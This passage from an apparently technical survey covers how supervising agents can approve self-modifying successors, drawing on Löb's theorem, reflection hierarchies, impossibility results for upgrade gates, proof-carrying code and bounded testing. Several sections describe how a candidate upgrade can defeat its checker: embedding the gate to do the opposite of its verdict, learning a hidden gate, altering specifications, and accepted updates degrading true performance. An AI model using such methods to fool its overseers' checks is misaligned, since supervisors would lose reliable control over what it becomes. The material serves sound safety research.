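2. To approve M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>1</sub> must prove that, for every action a, if M<sub>2</sub> takes a, then Safe(a).
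3. Getting from line 1 to line 2 without predicting M<sub>2</sub>'s choices requires Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) for every a.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this formula for a particular a only if T already proves Safe(a).
5. M<sub>1</sub> would therefore have to prove that every action open to M<sub>2</sub> is safe, including those M<sub>2</sub> would reject.

If some available action is dangerous and T is sound, M<sub>1</sub> cannot complete the argument, so it fails to approve a program that follows exactly the same standard of evidence as M<sub>1</sub>. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) summarises the result as requiring each agent in such a sequence to use a strictly weaker logical theory than the agent that built it.

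M<sub>1</sub> could avoid line 3 by predicting and checking each of M<sub>2</sub>'s actions in advance, but then it would have little reason to build M<sub>2</sub>. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to expect it to play to win. In the tiling argument, M<sub>1</sub> likewise cannot predict M<sub>2</sub>'s individual actions, so it may refer to them only in general statements such as "for every action a".

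The obstacle could also affect a Gödel machine. If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, its value depends partly on later rewrites. The only information the machine has about those later rewrites is that they will have been proved worthwhile. This may be why Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible difficulty for his implementation.

### A hierarchy with three proof systems

Now suppose the power company opens a second facility with its own planner and puts a site controller above both planners. To keep physical measurement out of the example, suppose also that the safety of each action is a statement about numbers, as it would be if the whole site were a known program.

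The workers prove statements in PA. The planners use PA<sub>1</sub>, which is PA plus a reflection principle for PA. For every formula φ(n), this principle supplies the axiom "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". The controller uses PA<sub>2</sub>, which adds the corresponding principle for PA<sub>1</sub>. The axiom includes "for every n" because the planner needs a single statement that covers all the actions A might take.

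A level can trust the proofs of the level below it. The planner reads A's code and proves that A takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe. By the reflection principle, every action that A takes is safe. The planner can therefore let A act without requiring it to submit its proofs. It can also accept any upgrade of A that still acts only on PA proofs, even if the new version finds them by a method that the planner couldn't have invented. The controller can authorise the planners in the same way.

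| Program that wants authority to act on its own proofs | Program that has to approve it | Does the argument work? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker using PA | Planner using PA<sub>1</sub> | Yes |
| Planner using PA<sub>1</sub> | Controller using PA<sub>2</sub> | Yes |
| Planner using PA<sub>1</sub> | The other planner, also using PA<sub>1</sub> | No |
| Worker that has adopted PA<sub>1</sub> | Its planner, using PA<sub>1</sub> | No, but the controller can approve it |
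| New version of the controller, using PA<sub>2</sub> | Present controller, using PA<sub>2</sub> | No |

The two planners can't authorise each other because each would need a reflection principle for PA<sub>1</sub>. If PA<sub>1</sub> proved that principle, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. One planner can still re-check the other's finished proofs, and since they share all their axioms, it will accept every valid one. But the first planner needs the controller's approval to hand over its facility for a night.

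Worker A might want to adopt PA<sub>1</sub> because it proves more than PA. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that certain sequences of numbers always reach zero, even though they can grow enormously first. PA proves this for each particular starting number, and even proves that it can do so for every starting number, but it does not prove the general statement. PA<sub>1</sub> proves the general statement by reflection, so A could use it to prove that a program computing these sequences always finishes.

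After this upgrade, the planner would accept every axiom that A uses but could no longer authorise A to act on its own; only the controller could. A worker's request for better mathematics may therefore have to go two levels up, while a request for a faster search method does not.

The controller has no level above it, so it has to rely on outside approval. Its designers could add a level that uses PA<sub>3</sub>, but then the new top level would have to rely on outside approval instead.

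### When consistency is enough

The planner doesn't always need the whole reflection principle. For some safety properties, it only needs to know that A's proof system is consistent.

Suppose A proves in PA that its scheduler, a fixed program with known inputs, never requests more than 55 kW. If PA is consistent, this claim is true. Anyone can find the scheduler's request at step n by running it for n steps. If the claim were false, the request would exceed 55 kW at some step, say step 5,000. Someone could then run the scheduler for 5,000 steps and turn the record of the calculation into a PA proof that the request at that step exceeds 55 kW. But PA also proves the opposite, since it follows from the general claim, so PA would be inconsistent.

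The argument works for every statement of the form "for every n, P(n)" where a finite computation settles each P(n). PA can carry out the argument itself, so if the planner's system were just PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", the planner could still authorise A to act on such claims. That axiom is much weaker than the reflection principle in PA<sub>1</sub>.

A consistent proof system can still prove false liveness claims, which are claims that something will eventually happen. One example is PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if PA is. A worker using it can prove that a program searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 will eventually find one. The search will never end, but no finite part of it contradicts the worker's claim. To rely on a liveness claim, the planner needs evidence that the worker's system is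 sound about such claims.

Consistency is also not enough to guarantee "never" claims about the physical world. A consistent system with a false axiom about A's power draw can prove a false limit, and no computation would expose the mistake because the error is about the hardware.

### Chains of successors

A hierarchy with three levels needs only three proof systems, but an agent that repeatedly replaces itself needs an approved system for every generation. If the first agent uses PA<sub>5</sub>, it can approve a successor that uses PA<sub>4</sub>, and so on down to PA. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and the chain ends with the fifth replacement, which uses PA and can't authorise another agent that uses PA. Extending the numbering to infinite ordinals doesn't prevent this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

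To avoid running out, the designers might try an endless sequence of systems S<sub>0</sub>, S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, …, each of which includes PA and proves the next one consistent. Löb's theorem excludes such a sequence if PA can also prove the general statement "for every n, S<sub>n</sub> proves that S<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent". Let X be the statement "every system in the sequence is inconsistent". The proof takes four steps:

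1. Suppose PA proves X. Every S<sub>n</sub> includes PA, so every S<sub>n</sub> proves that S<sub>n+1</sub> is inconsistent.
2. Every S<sub>n</sub> also proves that S<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, so every S<sub>n</sub> is inconsistent, which is what X states.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so PA proves "if PA proves X, then X".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Each system then proves both that the next is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so they are all inconsistent.

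The condition that PA can prove the general statement is essential, because without it some computable endless sequences of this kind are consistent. One way to construct such a sequence is to attach a guard to each promise. Let Guard(n) state that no number from 0 to n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. Let S<sub>n</sub> consist of PA and the axiom "if Guard(n), then S<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent". Gödel's method of self-reference allows this definition to refer to later members of the sequence.

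Suppose ZF is consistent. For any particular n, PA can check the numbers from 0 to n and prove Guard(n), so S<sub>n</sub> proves that S<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent. But PA can't prove that the guard holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore fails at step 3. Step 2 is true of this sequence, but PA can't carry it out for all the systems at once.

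The sequence is also consistent. If some S<sub>n</sub> were inconsistent, PA would refute its extra axiom and so prove both Guard(n) and the inconsistency of S<sub>n+1</sub>. PA proves only true statements about numbers, so S<sub>n+1</sub> really would be inconsistent, and by the same reasoning so would S<sub>n+2</sub> and every later system. All the guards would then hold, which means ZF is consistent. ZF could carry out this argument, so it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

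All the extra axioms in this sequence are therefore true, and every S<sub>n</sub> is sound about numbers. By the argument about consistency and "never" claims, each generation can authorise the next to act on proofs that a computable limit will never be exceeded. At least in a fully computable environment, an endless succession of agents can pass on this safety guarantee without losing the strength of PA. This is more than one might expect given the Löbian obstacle, but it does not cover liveness.

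### The procrastination paradox

For liveness, each agent needs its successor's system to be sound, but an endless chain of systems with this property leads to false conclusions. Suppose a worker has to run a backup once, at any time. Version n of the worker reasons in T<sub>n</sub>, which includes a reflection principle for T<sub>n+1</sub>. Each version runs the backup unless its system proves that some later version will.

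1. In T<sub>n</sub>, one can prove that version n + 1 either runs the backup or skips it.
2. If version n + 1 runs the backup, then some version after n runs it.
3. If version n + 1 skips it, then T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that a later version runs it. By the reflection principle, a later version does.
4. T<sub>n</sub> therefore proves that some version after n runs the backup, and version n skips it.

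The argument applies to every n, so no version ever runs the backup, even though each has a valid proof from its axioms that another version will. Fallenstein and Soares present this as one of two ways a naive design can fail. The other is the Löbian obstacle.

In a note for a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a general version of the result by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every system in an endless series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all the systems have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, the backup does happen, but at a version whose number is one of the extra ones.

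In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant finds the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite decision problems seem unlikely to arise. The paradox disappears if the backup has a deadline. If version 100 must run the backup whenever no earlier version has, it can't pass the task on. A deadline also turns the liveness property, "the backup eventually runs", into a safety property, "version 100 never finishes without a backup", which a finite computation can check. A planner that supervises a system with no planned end should therefore give each delegated task a deadline instead of accepting a promise that someone will eventually do it.

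### Two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two ways to build endless sequences of agents whose systems never fall below a chosen strength. The first applies guards to a full reflection principle instead of a statement of consistency. T<sub>n</sub> consists of PA and axioms of the form "if Guard(n) holds and T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ, then φ". The systems are consistent, and each agent can approve the next.

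The drawback is that every T<sub>n</sub> proves ZF inconsistent. In the backup example, PA proves that if Guard(n) holds, then T<sub>n</sub> can prove Guard(n) and go through the four steps, so version n skips the backup. But T<sub>0</sub> also proves that some later version runs the backup, so T<sub>0</sub> proves that the guard fails for that version, which means that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Almost all mathematicians believe that no such number exists. An agent might act on the false belief that ZF is inconsistent in a situation its designers did not foresee.

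The second construction, parametric polymorphism, uses one proof system, T<sub>κ</sub>, for all the agents. It extends PA with a new symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. Its extra axioms have the form "if κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ". If κ > 0 and a successor proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for the next κ − 1 steps.

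By induction, κ can be any natural number. If κ = 0, the extra axioms are true because their condition is false. If all the axioms are true for κ = n, then everything T<sub>κ</sub> proves is also true, which makes the axioms true for κ = n + 1. This argument, made from outside the system, shows that the agents' trust can last for any finite number of steps.

However, T<sub>κ</sub> can't prove that κ > 0. If it could, the axiom with 0 = 1 in place of φ would let T<sub>κ</sub> prove its own consistency. The agents' guarantees therefore depend on a condition they can't prove. It is also unclear what κ refers to in an agent's picture of the world. If κ counts the remaining steps of safe operation, a planner would presumably want to know its value before letting A replace itself again.

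### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver changes what permits an agent to act. He adds a predicate to the agent's language, Assert(φ), which means roughly that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. The system includes the axiom scheme φ → Assert(φ), called capture. It omits the reverse, Assert(φ) → φ, because adopting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that used it. The system also uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Adding either that assumption or Assert(φ) → φ would cause trouble with a sentence that denies its own assertibility.

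Starting from a system S that extends PA, Weaver builds an extended system that proves "every theorem of this system is assertible". This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the statement concludes only Assert(φ), not φ. He also shows that if S is sound, the extended system proves neither a false statement of arithmetic nor the assertibility of one. Consistency of S isn't enough to guarantee this. If S is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

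An agent then follows a "box rule" that lets it act on Assert(φ) whenever it may act on φ. The machine with an assistant can therefore act on a report that the assistant has proved a statement, without fetching the proof.

Weaver describes two cases in which the seemingly simpler approach of letting the machine act on Prov(φ) fails. The machine might prove "φ, or φ is provable" without proving either part. It might also prove that every instance of a general statement is provable without being able to prove the general statement, as PA does with Goodstein's theorem. His axioms turn both results into statements the machine may act on.

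All this concerns an assistant that only supplies theorems. The problem becomes much harder if a second agent acts on its own. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to forbid the second agent from acting. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

For agents that do act, he introduces an endless list of constants κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub>, …, each exactly one larger than the next. Agent M<sub>i</sub> may act if it proves that the action makes its goal assertible κ<sub>i</sub> times over, meaning that Assert is applied κ<sub>i</sub> times. If M<sub>2</sub> acts, M<sub>1</sub> can show that it is assertible that the goal is assertible κ<sub>2</sub> times over. This makes κ<sub>2</sub> + 1 applications of Assert, which equals κ<sub>1</sub>, so M<sub>1</sub> may activate M<sub>2</sub>. M<sub>2</sub> can activate M<sub>3</sub>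 in the same way. M<sub>1</sub> must also be able to prove that M<sub>2</sub> will do something once activated.

The constants can't all be ordinary natural numbers, because a sequence of natural numbers can't decrease forever. The system is still consistent if S is, since each proof uses only finitely many of the constants. Weaver thinks a standard solution is unlikely unless someone changes the problem. His agents also can't conclude that the goal will be achieved, only that this is assertible many times over. The designers have to supply the missing step by deciding that S is sound and that repeated assertibility is a good enough reason to act.

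Each of these constructions avoids the theorem about endless sequences by weakening a different part of its premises. The guarded systems prove each promise but do not prove that all the guards hold. Parametric polymorphism makes its promise conditional on κ > 0, and Weaver's system proves only that its consistency is assertible. Another response is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

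### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Hibbard argues that agents in a finite universe don't need Peano arithmetic (PA), because it is a theory of infinitely many numbers. He uses a physical limit of about 10<sup>124</sup> bits on the information the universe can hold over the next trillion years. A theory about a finite set of objects is consistent, and a program can in principle decide every statement in it by checking every case. Such a theory also can't express its own consistency in the usual way, because that statement refers to infinitely many possible proofs.

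This avoids Gödel's theorem as usually stated, but it may not reduce the computation that delegation requires. For any statement φ and any fixed length, PA can already prove "if φ has a PA proof no longer than this, then φ". A finite search either finds such a proof, in which case PA proves φ, or shows that none exists. But the obvious way for the planner to use this fact is to search through all the proofs itself, which is the work it was trying to delegate to A. Hibbard accepts that real agents may lack the resources to go through all the cases and may have to search for proofs instead.

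A more practical objection is that engineers can keep the top level fixed. If the controller always uses PA<sub>2</sub> and never changes, it can authorise planners that use PA<sub>1</sub> and workers that use PA. The same approach works with only one proof system. The designers can require every new version of a program to act only on proofs that a fixed kernel accepts, and to impose the same requirement on its own successors. A gate needs no reflection principle to check a proof that a new version meets this requirement. People who believe that the kernel's axioms are true can then conclude that every later version acts safely, even though the programs can't prove this themselves.

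For a system with a limited purpose, this seems to be a good answer. Its main drawback is that the axioms can't change, and some of them will probably have to. If the company replaces a power supply and the site limit rises to 120 kW, someone has to replace the old axiom. The kernel can't derive the new axiom from the old ones, so the new one has to come from a trusted measurement or a person. The same is true of a stronger mathematical system.

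A fixed top level also has to remain in control. If a planner can start programs on outside computers, the controller's rules must cover those programs too. If a planner is produced by machine learning, its designers may not know whether it contains a process that reasons about its own successors, so they would have to enforce the boundary from outside.

The arrangement therefore does not let every level rewrite itself based on its own proofs, because the controller cannot. When the controller needs a new proof system, the people responsible for the site have to decide whether to trust the new system.

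## What an automatic checker can and cannot decide

If worker A submits an upgrade without a proof, the planner needs a gate that examines the upgrade itself. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate judges every possible upgrade correctly. They also identify restrictions under which a gate can offer guarantees, but each restriction rules out something the planner would want.

### An upgrade that defeats the gate

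The proof uses a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if program p, given the input 0, halts and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0, so a program that outputs 0 and a program that runs forever both score 0. With p as the current program, q as the proposed replacement and V as the gate, the two requirements are:

- Soundness: for all p and q, if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- Completeness: for all p and q, if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

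Suppose some gate V meets both.

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V(p, q) and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. It outputs 0 if V returns 1, and outputs 1 if V returns 0.
3. V always halts, so q does too.
4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. V has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so V is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. V has rejected a real improvement, so V is not complete.

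Kleene's recursion theorem shows that q can contain its own number, as step 2 requires, without circularity. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Here, f(e) is the program that runs V(p, e) and outputs the opposite, so there is a program q that behaves like f(q).

In the power example, A's upgrade could contain a copy of the planner's gate and, at startup, run that copy on the upgrade's own code. If the copy returns "accept", the upgrade sits idle from then on. If it returns "reject", the upgrade works twice as fast as the current version. The gate always gives the same verdict on the upgrade, so the upgrade is either a good program or a bad one, and the verdict is wrong in both cases.

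The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Programs that compute the same outputs can run at different speeds, but the construction still works for long-run speed, because the time the upgrade spends running the gate at startup makes no difference in the long run.

Once p is fixed, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no new techniques. They add an explicit candidate that uses the gate against itself, a formal version of an agent learning to satisfy its evaluator instead of improving. The theorem concerns the worst case. It does not imply that a gate will often be wrong about ordinary upgrades, or that useful gates are impossible for restricted kinds of programs.

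### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

The planner might not need a verdict on every upgrade. It could ask A for a list of proposals and look for an improvement among them. Formally, a searcher receives the current program and the code of the program that generates the list. It must always halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

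Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher can always find an improvement when the list contains one and also never return a program that isn't an improvement. They construct a list whose first entry, q, runs the searcher on that same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. Every other entry is a copy of the current program p, which scores 0. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it doesn't pick q, then q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has either found nothing or returned p. Having the generator's code doesn't help the searcher because the generator can also refer to the searcher's code.

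Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every real improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. The gate halts on every sequence of flips, so for any given pair it can use only finitely many sequences. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a statistical counterpart for long series of changes, in which a gate that fails to control both kinds of error either lets unsafe changes accumulate or stops the system improving.

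The planner could also hide its gate. Worker A then can't copy the gate's code into an upgrade, but an upgrade that defeats the gate still exists, and A might find a similar one by learning from past verdicts. Secrecy therefore protects against only some attackers. Changing the gate's internal state between decisions has the same weakness, because for each state there is a candidate that defeats the gate.

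A gate that consults a person is not a program, so the theorems don't apply to it. The person may still judge incorrectly, but these proofs give no reason to expect that.

### Replacing one agent among several

In an appendix, Moser and colleagues extend the result to a system with a proposer, a reviewer and an orchestrator that passes messages between them. The gate has to decide whether to replace the proposer while everything else stays fixed. Because the other parts are fixed programs, a compiler can combine them with any proposer into one program, whose score serves as the proposer's score. The earlier proof then applies almost unchanged. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then behaves like a bad proposer if the gate accepts it and like a good one if the gate rejects it.

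The proof requires that replacing the proposer alone can change the whole system's score, a condition they call controllability. The facility would normally meet this condition, since replacing A with an idle version would reduce the total work. The condition would fail if B could always take over all of A's jobs without reducing the total work. No replacement of A would then be an improvement, so a gate that rejected everything would be both sound and complete.

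The appendix does not cover simultaneous changes to A and B, but a gate that handled them correctly would also have to handle the case in which B's "change" leaves B as it is. The impossibility therefore also applies to the planner's harder task.

The argument requires a link between the candidate's behaviour and the gate's verdict. The proposer can create this link by asking the reviewer, watching which proposals succeed, or reading the reviewer's comments. Moser and colleagues write that the construction fails if candidates come from a source that receives no feedback and cannot model the reviewer. They consider this a strong restriction, and it is especially strong in a hierarchy that keeps running, because A learns something from every rejection.

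Even complete independence between the generator and the gate wouldn't restore the guarantee by itself. A generator that lists every program in numerical order works independently of the gate, yet its list includes the program that defeats the gate. Although independence makes such a proposal unlikely, a guarantee requires limiting which programs the generator can produce.

### Changes that carry a proof

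The planner can keep soundness if it gives up completeness. It accepts an upgrade only if the upgrade comes with a proof, in a fixed sound proof system, that it is an improvement. The Gödel machine applies this rule to itself. Checking a finished proof always takes finite time, but Moser and colleagues show that the check misses infinitely many real improvements.

A program could list every pair (p, q) that such a gate would accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list exactly the real improvements. For any q with J(q) = 1, such a list would contain (p, q) for every p with J(p) = 0. Anyone could then find J(p) for any program p by running p while reading the list, until either p outputs 1 or (p, q) appears. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The gate must also miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, adding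 those pairs to its list would make the list complete.

With this score, the hard part is proving that the current program p fails. If the planner already knows that p scores 0, the record of a successful run is a simple certificate for any better program q. For a safety property, it is the new program that is hard to prove things about. Some upgrades never request more than 55 kW but can't be proved safe, so a planner that insists on proofs will reject them.

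Proof-carrying code turned this kind of gate into practical engineering. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, that has to run code from an untrusted application. The method works as follows:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It consists of rules that turn any program into a logical formula, axioms for proving such formulas, and a precondition that the kernel guarantees when it calls the program.
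2. The application's author applies the rules to the program. The resulting formula states that every operation in the program will respect the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the machine code.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it has received and checks that the proof proves this formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

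In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data only if the tag is not zero. For a seven-instruction program that increments the data, the formula states that both addresses are readable and that the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. Because the kernel itself derives the formula, tampering with the code normally makes the proof fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

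Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which network packets an application receives. Generating a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, and checking one took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C code. The filters ran about ten times faster than filters in the usual interpreted language, which checked every memory access as it happened. One filter needed 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured, to save as much time as checking its proof had taken.

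This division of labour suits a hierarchy. The planner could publish a policy that limits power requests, and A would have to find the proof. If the proof is hard to find, A can change the upgrade to make it easier. Necula and Lee mention adding run-time checks for this purpose, which slow the program somewhat. A's upgrade might include a small routine that blocks any request above 55 kW, so that A only has to prove something about that routine. The gate is still incomplete, but A can often replace a safe program that has no proof with a similar one that does.

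The proof shows only that a filter obeys the policy, so a filter that rejects every packet would pass. The packet filters had no loops. For programs with loops, the program's author has to supply invariants, statements that remain true on each pass, and these can be very hard to find. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula doubts that his method of finding proofs would scale to realistic programs and suggests compilers that produce a proof along with the machine code. The kernel's safety still depends on the checker being correct and the policy being sound.

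Finding proofs has since become easier. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built formally verified checkers for the output of several kinds of automatic solver. One of these checkers is as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its type. The checkers prevent a bug in a solver from causing a false verdict. The specifications and the ordinary code that protects them remain more vulnerable, because an agent that can alter the specification can obtain a valid proof of the wrong statement.

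Eisenach and colleagues use a related method in L3M. An agent can write itself a new tool as a Lean program whose type lists the permissions it needs, and the system accepts the tool only if the agent already has those permissions. One theorem shows that file tools can't name a path outside the agent's own directories. The theorem covers only the text of the path, so a separate check at run time has to catch links that lead outside those directories.

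### Tests with a time limit

The other solution is to ask a question that a finite test can answer. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, J<sub>T</sub>(p), which is 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. The searcher considers only the first B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one. It runs the current program and each proposal for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current program.

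This procedure always halts. It returns only proposals that improve the bounded score, and it finds one if the list contains any, as long as the generator produces its proposals in the time allowed. The candidate from the earlier proofs runs the whole searcher inside itself. The searcher may have to run several programs for T steps each, so here the candidate can't finish within T steps and scores 0.

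The limits can vary, as long as the gate can calculate them before the test begins. The impossibility applies again when the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit the gate has set.

A worker interacts with its surroundings, so a realistic test has to cover what happens after each of its actions. Moser and colleagues show that the expected reward is computable if there are finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on the computation in each round, and rational numbers for all probabilities and rewards. The environment's probabilities must also be computable. The gate can then go through every possible history, but there may be too many for this to be practical. With 10 possible observations per round and 20 rounds, there can be 10<sup>20</sup> histories, so a real gate would have to test a sample.

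### What bounded tests cost at each level

The time limit defeats the self-referential candidate because the gate may run longer than the programs it tests. In a hierarchy, checking time therefore grows with each level. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

If a test of a worker takes 1 million steps and the planner's gate simulates 10 proposals, the gate needs about 10 million steps for one decision. Suppose the site controller above the planner chooses among 10 proposed replacements for this gate. Simulating one decision by each takes about 100 million steps. A gate another level up would need about 1 billion. The true figures are slightly higher because each gate also runs the current program and generates the proposals.

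These step counts are still manageable, but a single decision is weak evidence of a gate's quality. If every gate above the planner has to observe 100 decisions by each proposed gate, the controller needs 10 billion steps and the next level needs 10 trillion. At a billion steps per second, that takes 10 seconds for the controller and nearly three hours for the level above. The old gate can stay in service meanwhile, but improvements near the top will arrive slowly.

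Proofs avoid this multiplication because the controller can check a proof about a new gate without simulating the gate. The checking time depends on the length of the proof rather than on how long the gate runs. It may therefore make sense to test workers, which change often and do measurable work, and to require proofs for gates, which are smaller and change less often.

### How accepted updates can make a system worse

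A bounded gate can decide every update correctly by its own score while the system gets steadily worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates that involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate.

Suppose the facility handles six kinds of job, and the planner's test counts how many kinds A completes correctly within one second. Customers are happy to wait two seconds. The original version of A completes all six correctly but takes two seconds for each. Each upgrade makes A fast at one kind of job but unable to handle another.

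| Version of A | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Not handled | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First upgrade | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second upgrade | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third upgrade | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three upgrades because each one raises the bounded score by 1. Meanwhile, A goes from being able to do six kinds of job to only three. The gate can't detect this loss because it never waits long enough for the slow jobs to succeed. With 2k kinds of job, the same construction gives k upgrades that together raise the bounded score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k.

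A longer test would reveal the problem immediately. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the test short in each round and occasionally repeating it with a larger budget. In the facility, the controller could run the longer tests and compare A with the version from several upgrades earlier, since a comparison with only the previous version would show a smaller loss. The planner would have to keep old versions to be able to restore one. It is not yet known how quickly the true score can fall if A learns when the longer tests take place.

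### Limiting what a successor can get accepted

A supervisor that can't determine whether an upgrade is better may still be able to limit what the upgrade can do. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a condition under which a new version can't get anything accepted that the old one couldn't. The paper discusses successive versions of a system, not supervisors, but a supervisor could approve only upgrades that meet the condition.

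Lu describes a system by the tasks for which it can get a solution accepted. Its native reach is the set of tasks it can get accepted with its default permissions and information. Its closure frontier is the larger set it could get accepted with any additional support that the rules allow. Each attempt leaves a record, which a checker examines. The new version's native reach stays inside the old version's frontier if two conditions hold:

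- Any task that the new checker accepts on the basis of a given record, the old checker would also have accepted on that record.
- Any record that the new version can produce by default, the old version could have produced with some permitted support.

If the new version gets a task accepted, it does so with some record. By the second condition, the old rules permitted that record, and by the first, the old checker would have accepted it. The task was therefore already inside the old frontier.

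Suppose A can reorder jobs by default and can also adjust the cooling if the planner agrees. An upgrade that adjusts the cooling by default has a larger native reach but the same frontier. An upgrade that can also reset the power limiter may get results accepted that the old A could not have produced, and it violates the second condition.

Comparing two lists of permissions is easy, but no program can compare the acceptance rules of two arbitrary checkers in every case. The practical solution is to keep the checker outside A and unchanged. Comparing each component separately can also give false alarms, because a new checker may accept more kinds of record while the permissions still rule out the extra ones. Lu proves that moving a test from the permissions to the checker, or back, doesn't change either set of tasks, so the supervisor should compare the combined effect of the permissions and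 the checker.

The result also assumes that the checkers are correct. In one of Lu's examples, a function should return an element of a three-item list, or a default value if the index is out of range. A checker that tries only the indices 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts a repair that still returns the last item instead of the default for the index −1. A successor can therefore stay within this checker's limits and submit faulty repairs.

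Lu illustrates the difference between better search and wider permissions with an experiment on program repair. Each program combines 4 or 8 yes-or-no inputs in pairs through a tree of AND, OR and XOR operators (XOR is true if exactly one input is true). Every operator starts as AND, and the repair agent has to match a hidden table of correct outputs by changing operators. Depending on its permission mask, the agent may change either only the lowest row of operators or all of them.

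Lu compared blind search with guided search. Blind search submits candidates in a fixed order. Guided search uses the same order, but after each failure it receives an input the candidate got wrong and the correct output, then skips later candidates that make the same mistake. Lu ran both on every reachable target in 16 orders, for a total of 36,864 paired runs.

| Inputs | Operators the agent may change | Reachable targets | Average submissions, blind | Average submissions, guided |
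|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest row | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Lowest row | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

Guided search needed far fewer submissions but could solve exactly the same targets. Only the wider mask made new targets reachable, and Lu proves this for one family of targets at every size. The four-input target in this family is "(first AND second) OR (third AND fourth)". If the first two inputs are true and the others false, the correct output is true. Under the narrower mask, the top operator must remain AND. The operator on the right receives two false inputs, and AND, OR and XOR all return false for these, so the top AND also returns false, whatever the agent changes.

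The experiment is a clear demonstration, but on a very small problem. It used no language model or other neural network, the checker had the correct output for every input, and the programs came in only two sizes. The counts exclude the work of filtering candidates before submission, so computing time would fall by less than the number of submissions. Lu did not test a supervisor that approves successors.

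Lu's condition also doesn't show whether a successor is better, since an upgrade that does no work at all satisfies it. The planner would need separate evidence of improvement, perhaps from a bounded test, and could use the condition to limit the damage if that evidence was misleading.

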